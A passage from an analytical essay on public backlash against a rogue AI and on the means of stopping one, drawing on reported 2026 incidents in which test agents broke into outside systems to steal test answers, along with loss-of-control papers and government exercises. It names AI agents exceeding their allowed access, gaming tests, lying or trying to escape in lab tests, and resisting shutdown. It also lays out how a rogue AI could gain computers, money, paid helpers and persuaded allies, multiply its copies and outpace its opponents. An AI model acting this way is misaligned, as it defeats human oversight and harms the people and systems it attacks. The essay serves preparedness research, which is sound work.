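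But if people blame one company, they may not act against the others. California sued OpenAI and not Anthropic, and OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has. Anthropic's incidents were much smaller and it had found them itself, so there were good reasons to treat the companies differently. Even so, a judgment that made OpenAI's tests safer would not directly prevent a similar accident at a competitor.

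### Would people who profit from AI defend it?

Armed groups rarely have many respectable supporters, but AI companies have shareholders, employees, customers and governments that count on them for growth and military strength. Some people therefore expect that if AI causes harm, everyone who would lose money or influence from a crackdown will form a bloc to defend it. The bloc could dispute the evidence, fund election campaigns and warn about foreign competitors.

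In August 2025, before the break-ins, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. After the break-ins, OpenAI called the law group's lawsuit "completely without merit". California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by sending mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI's lawyers might describe that differently, and most companies in trouble resist subpoenas.

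There was less sign of a united front. Anthropic followed OpenAI's announcement by publishing its own failures, but its post explained at some length why they were less serious than OpenAI's. Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that helps others govern their use of AI and would profit from stricter rules, told the Associated Press that testing must become more rigorous before people get access to AI systems. Hugging Face, the main victim, also makes its money from AI. It praised OpenAI's cooperation, so the attack did not turn it into an opponent, at least in public.

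Criticism of the companies also crossed party lines, which makes it harder for an industry to rely on one party. Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. California's attorney general, a Democrat, filed the state's lawsuit. He says in the complaint that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, so a state that sues an AI company may still want the industry to prosper.

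The people who opposed the backlash were defending companies and the freedom to develop AI. Nobody argued that the agents should be left running, and OpenAI shut down its own prototype. A business cannot sell a model that ignores instructions, so its owners normally have as much reason as anyone to stop a rogue AI.

The bloc could still do damage earlier by persuading governments not to regulate tests like these or by casting doubt on the first signs of trouble. The danger would be greater if a rogue AI kept making money for its owners while pursuing its own aims, because the owners would then have a reason not to examine its behavior too closely.

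### What minor harm can tell us about grave harm

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier warning signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger and included bills, lawsuits, a national taskforce and a possible first major use of the EU's new powers. But it fell far short of what they want, an end to the race towards superintelligence.

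They expect people to get used to such incidents, so that slightly more determined or more competent escape attempts by AI will not be news. So far the reaction to the break-ins has not faded. The more burdensome measures came two to four months after the first disclosure, as more victims emerged. The reaction may still fade if agents break into someone's computers every month and nothing terrible follows.

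They also argue that a warning helps mainly those who were ready for it. Their example is the September 11 attacks, which gave an excuse to members of the US government who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Before OpenAI disclosed anything, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had called for government testing of powerful models. A bill that appears two days after an incident probably existed in some form beforehand. The European Commission could send its requests in October because its enforcement powers had started in August.

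The reaction in 2026 is weak evidence of how people would react if an AI killed thousands. Whether people expect a strong or a weak reaction to grave harm, they would not expect governments to halt AI development over stolen test answers. Suppose a reaction as modest as the one in 2026 had an 80 percent chance of occurring if grave harm would provoke a strong reaction, and a 95 percent chance if it would provoke a weak one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then lower their probability for the first from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

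Harm also does not grow steadily with an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People could see many minor break-ins and then a catastrophe, without any event in between that was serious enough to frighten them but small enough to survive.

In 2026 the people responsible could also still intervene. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems, Anthropic stopped its tests within a day, and OpenAI could disable its prototype. A system that killed people and resisted being switched off would anger people far more, but they might have much less power over it.

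## What a rogue AI would need from people

Civilians could hurt an armed group by withholding food, money or recruits, or by informing on it. A rogue AI would not need food or a place to sleep, but it would need computers, electricity and somebody to replace broken parts. How much a backlash could hurt it depends on which of these things it can get only from willing people.

No rogue AI is known to have kept itself running for long, so the evidence comes from what today's AI runs on, from theory, and from exercises in which officials acted out a crisis.

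### What keeps an AI running

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, robots and production. Gruetzemacher thinks it would need all five to operate worldwide, though some might be enough for it to survive in one region. Money, legal cover and silence also matter as long as people own the infrastructure, though he does not list them.

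| Input | Must people give it willingly? | Could an AI buy or steal it? | Could machines supply it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | No | Both | Already built, but people own it |
| Electricity | No | Both, usually along with the computers | Partly; people run and repair the grid |
| Repair and new chips | Mostly | Buy | Partly; people do much of the work |
| Money | No | Steal, or earn | Yes, if software can earn it |
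| Physical labour | Mostly | Buy | Only some routine work |
| Legal cover | Yes | Buy, through a person or company | No |
| Not being reported | Yes, once people know | Buy | No |

Cloud companies rent computers to almost anyone who pays, and criminals have long run software on machines they broke into. Some of the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also stored data and relayed traffic there. But the most capable models need many specialised chips with fast connections between them, and most of those chips are in large data centres that belong to a few companies. A company that unknowingly rents servers to a rogue AI is supporting it willingly, but can cut it off after finding out.

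An AI that has access to a running computer normally has electricity too. A server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, so a large system needs a large power connection. Much of the grid runs automatically, but people still operate the power stations and repair the lines, and they can disconnect a building by hand.

Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, probably mostly because of faulty hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rogue AI could not easily steal or replace this supply chain. But chips last for years, so cutting off new ones would limit the AI's growth long before it stopped the AI from running.

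Money is easier to steal than most of the other inputs. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. An AI could also earn money by writing software. Its customers would not need to share its aims, just as people did not need to support the Real IRA to buy its smuggled tobacco. But exchanges and banks can freeze accounts, and money is useful only as long as people will accept it for servers or repairs.

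A rogue AI could also pay people for physical labour. A technician who replaces a faulty part needs a wage and a work order, and may never ask who sent the order. Robots do a lot of repetitive work in factories and warehouses, but in 2026 people still do most of the repairs in data centres and power stations, so a rogue AI could not yet do without them.

No major legal system lets an AI own a building or sign a lease in its own name, so a person or company would have to do so on its behalf. An AI on stolen computers could manage without legal cover for a while. One that still runs on its developer's servers gets legal cover, power and repairs from the developer, which can withdraw them all.

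Almost anyone who notices a rogue AI can report it, including a technician, a bank clerk or a customer. Villagers in Anbar or Ayacucho usually knew who the rebels were and chose whether to report them. People who don't know they are dealing with an AI make no such choice, so the AI doesn't have to win their loyalty or frighten them to keep them silent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better tracking of computing resources, which would help people notice a rogue AI, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which would make it safer to report one.

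In 2026, a rogue AI would still depend on many people, but it would need to pay most of them rather than persuade them, so it would depend less on goodwill than nearly any armed group does. However, if people do not know what they are supporting, a single announcement may be enough to make thousands of them stop at once.

### The case that backlash would not be decisive

An armed group can lose its volunteers after a massacre. A rogue AI that needed more workers would start more copies of itself. The copies would presumably not desert out of disgust at the killing, and they would have no relatives in the villages it attacked.

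The Real IRA lost standing after the Omagh bombing among the people it claimed to represent. A rogue AI might not claim to represent anyone, in which case it would have no such standing to lose. Like the rebels who funded themselves with diamonds, it could then do a great deal of harm without losing anything it needed.

Threats might not work either. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a powerful rogue AI would have different motives from human enemies and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Officials would struggle to work out what an AI would fear if they did not know what it wanted.

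Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about deterrence. If governments could shut down infrastructure quickly and keep society going meanwhile, an AI considering a takeover would be less sure of success and might not try. This kind of deterrence requires only that the AI care whether its plan works, not that it feel fear or shame. It would not prevent harm that no system had planned, such as harm from many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene.

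These arguments mainly concern how the AI would react to being hated. People could still act against it, and the groups in Sierra Leone and northern Uganda suffered most from opponents who had never supported them.

### The case that it would

Data centres would be easy to raid because each has an owner, an address and a power bill. Aum Shinrikyo was easy to raid for similar reasons. An owner who learns that a machine is helping to kill people also has strong reasons to turn it off, including lawsuits, criminal charges and lost customers.

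Governments can restrict chip exports, cut power to a site and order cloud companies to disconnect a customer. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips to China, though smugglers get some through.

The incidents of 2026 have also led companies to prepare ways to shut down their AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It adds that powerful systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull". Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Rep. Lieu's office argued for a shutdown mechanism in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

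All of this assumes that the owners and governments want to stop the AI. A government that found it useful might give it computers and electricity and keep others away from them, as Sudan gave the Lord's Resistance Army bases and weapons. Public anger in other countries could then stop the AI only through sanctions or force, which are slow. A company might also hesitate to shut the system down if it still made money and the evidence against it was disputed.

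Most of the people a rogue AI would depend on in 2026 would be suppliers, landlords and technicians who had never thought of themselves as its supporters. Few of them would feel any loyalty that made them reluctant to stop helping it. The argument that a rogue AI would have no supporters to lose overlooks these people.

### When gains grow with size

The armed group in the earlier worked example gained 100 fighters a month regardless of its size, so raising its monthly losses from 8 to 12 percent weakened it without destroying it.

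A rogue AI's gains might grow with its size, because each copy could earn or take the means to run more copies. The figures below are also invented. The AI starts with 1,250 copies and adds 10 percent a month, while its opponents shut down a fixed percentage of its copies.

| Monthly losses | Net change per month | Copies after one year | Copies after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | +2% | 1,585 | 4,101 |
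| 10% | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 12% | −2% | 981 | 372 |
| 20% | −10% | 353 | 2 |

The same increase in losses, from 8 to 12 percent, now determines whether the system expands steadily or eventually disappears. A response that is slightly too weak fails completely in the long run, though after a year it may look like a partial success. Opponents can also slow the system's growth. If computer owners secured their machines well enough to cut growth from 10 to 7 percent a month, losses of 8 percent would make the system shrink.

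If nobody responds for six months, the system grows from 1,250 copies to about 2,200. Losses of 12 percent a month would then take 28 months to bring it back to 1,250, or nearly five months for each month of delay.

The timing matters even more if opponents can shut down only a fixed number of copies, say 150 a month. If they start at once, the system adds 125 copies in the first month but loses 150, and it is gone after about 19 months. If they start two months later, the system has 1,512 copies and adds 151 a month, so it keeps growing despite the shutdowns. Police raids work roughly like this because the number of officers is limited. An order to every cloud company would be more like shutting down a fixed percentage of the copies.

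Real growth would fall below 10 percent as the system ran out of computers it could rent or take, which would give people more time. But the example suggests that anger which builds over years, as it did against the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, might come too late to stop a system that multiplies.

### The price of switching AI off

Shutting down AI would take something away from many people, who use it for work, advice and companionship, whereas few civilians lost anything they needed when the police arrested Real IRA members. If only one AI system were dangerous, its owner could turn it off and leave the rest running. Stopping a system would do much more harm if it had spread to networks and power supplies that everyone else uses.

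Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they affect.

| Class | What people shut down | Likely harm from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the internet, robots | Severe economic damage; failing supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people |

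He suggests that leaders should use a class of response when the AI's damage would be about as large as the damage from the response. They would have to decide while still uncertain about the danger. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would do 100 units of damage, and a shutdown that was certain to stop it would do 20. The shutdown is worth it if leaders think the danger is at least 20 percent likely to be real. If society comes to rely on AI so much that the same shutdown would do 60 units of damage, they need to be at least 60 percent sure. Greater reliance therefore delays the response, and a growing system needs that extra time more than anything else.

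People could lose much of their power over AI even if no system turned against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Workers can strike, customers can boycott a company, and a government needs citizens who earn enough to pay taxes.

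If AI does the work, people have less power to put pressure on companies and governments. A company can replace strikers with AI, and people without wages have little spending to withhold. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Competition also discourages close human oversight, because a company that insists on it may lose business to one that does not.

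Kulveit and colleagues expect people to find this hard to resist even if they see it coming. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of the gains on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on human agency: "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment when we lose it". Backlash usually needs such a moment. Crowds marched in Mogadishu the day after the Zoobe bombing, but people seem unlikely to march against gradual changes that make their lives more convenient.

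The argument depends on how far and how fast AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. A backlash could interrupt that progress, especially if it came while employers and governments still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that even brutal states and economies in the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That dependence is still strong in 2026, so people who wanted to restrict AI would have more leverage now than they might later.

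### Why threatened people may fail to unite

AI and a crackdown would harm different people at different times. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people who want to keep AI from replacing humans and a movement that wants to replace them, so the opponent in the model is a group of people rather than a rogue AI.

Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The parts fight one battle at a time, and the odds in each battle equal the ratio of the two parts' strengths. The winner gains ground, and a side loses when all its parts have lost their ground.

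In one case their formula covers, the replacement movement is five times as strong as its opponents overall but has ten parts. If the opponents are united, they are twice as strong as any one part and win the whole conflict about 50 percent of the time. Their chance falls to 17 percent if they split into two, and to about 1 in 10,000 if they split into five.

Uniting costs each member something now, in return for a better chance of benefits later. In the model a member joins if

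(b/c) × Δq / (eʳ − 1) > 1

where c is the cost of joining, b is the yearly benefit after a victory, Δq is how much unity raises the chance of winning, and r measures how heavily the member discounts the future. Uniting two halves in the example above raises the chance by about 0.33. If b equals c, a patient member with r = 0.05 gets 6.5 and joins. An impatient one with r = 0.5 gets about 0.5 and waits.

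Members also wait if they underestimate the harm to themselves, expect to gain from the other side's victory, or think the outcome is already certain. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, some of whom thought in 2022 that image generators were overhyped. A year later the generators were much better, and many artists were losing work. Park and Tegmark also collect statements by AI executives that could encourage people to wait, but accept that these do not prove that the executives intended to divide anyone.

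Open violence by a rogue AI would remove some of these reasons. People would not need much patience to oppose something that might soon kill them. But they could still decide that resistance was hopeless, and a country that had suffered no attacks might leave the burden of a shutdown to others.

The model probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. Any member can veto unity in the model, but real coalitions can start without everyone, as the one against Islamic State did.

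### Could an AI win willing helpers?

AI systems are already better than most people at persuading strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours.

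The last experiment measured actual behavior by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones in each policy conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

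But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that relied on people it had persuaded would probably have to keep talking to them.

Giving a few pence to a respected charity is also very different from helping a system that has killed people. The donors took no risk, while a rogue AI's helpers could go to prison and would have to ignore news of the killings. Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, so we can infer little from the results about people who would rather not talk.

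A rogue AI would need to persuade only a few people. If it asked a million and 1 in 100,000 agreed, it would have ten helpers, and ten people with the right access could be more useful than a large crowd of sympathisers. But if 1 in 1,000 went to the police, there would be 1,000 reports. These numbers are invented, but armed groups do face this problem, because anyone they try to recruit might inform on them.

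Some people might help a rogue AI without much persuasion. A few would do it for money. Others may believe that AI ought to replace humanity. Park and Tegmark quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who has argued that people should embrace succession by AI. Someone who agrees with him may still be unwilling to help a particular system hurt people. But once people have taken an AI's side, they may excuse its violence, as men from pro-Taliban tribes in Afghanistan did when the Taliban harmed them.

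A government or company that thought it could use the AI would be a more valuable helper than any of these people. It could provide hardware, power and legal cover together, and it might help more because it hoped to gain something than because the AI had persuaded it.

### How ready are governments?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation ran four times in 2025, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world.

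The players' response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if an AI was. They did not think the United States could do both. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore make an enemy of a country whose help was essential. It could also misdirect public anger, as happened after Aum's gas attack in Matsumoto.

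Players also found that the government had little ability to shut down selected systems. Private companies owned most of them, and some of the robots came from abroad. Players wanted a list of what to unplug first, backup communications and a plan written in advance, but said the country had not done the thinking such a plan would require. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as in the scenario. In some runs, they discussed whether the public would act on its own, much as villagers in Peru and Algeria did.

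European officials ran into similar problems with a less extreme simulated crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks, and they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a crisis at all.

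Somani and colleagues likewise found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Such thresholds matter partly because people cooperate less when they do not know the threshold for disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

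Mengesha thinks AI companies and governments invest too little in preparation because everyone shares the benefits, while whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the costs. He proposes a public register in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, so that each could plan around the others.

These exercises are limited evidence. Each RAND session lasted about two hours, and the players described what they thought the government could do rather than trying to shut anything down. All of the exercises took place before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of July 2026, and some preparations have advanced since then. In China, President Xi Jinping had already called in April 2025 for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic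 AI Risk* (2025).

### When people cannot regain control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher builds his plan on the distinction between these two cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, from "strict" loss, which is permanent.

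In cases where stopping the system is very disruptive, people first have to contain it by cutting off what it runs on, then eliminate it before they restore service. If they restore service too early, they may have to start over. Leaving networks disconnected for good would be safer but would mean giving up much of the modern economy. A long shutdown would also require public patience, because people who supported it in the first week might not support it after two months without normal supplies of food or medicine.

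The most drastic measures against a rogue AI may not work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Gruetzemacher, who draws on this work, notes that a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, though even a partial one could disrupt an AI. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

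Neither response plans nor public anger help in the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher wants people to prevent them by keeping physical control of what an AI would need. Robots could have hardware that requires regular authorisation from equipment people control. Power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no software can override. He thinks such measures are easier to agree on than a pause in AI development, but admits that it is unclear who could manage so large an effort, and that it may achieve little unless many countries take part.

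He also wants governments to make shutdowns easier to survive, so that leaders will dare to order them. Researchers have studied how to feed people after infrastructure collapses, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has yet acted on their findings.
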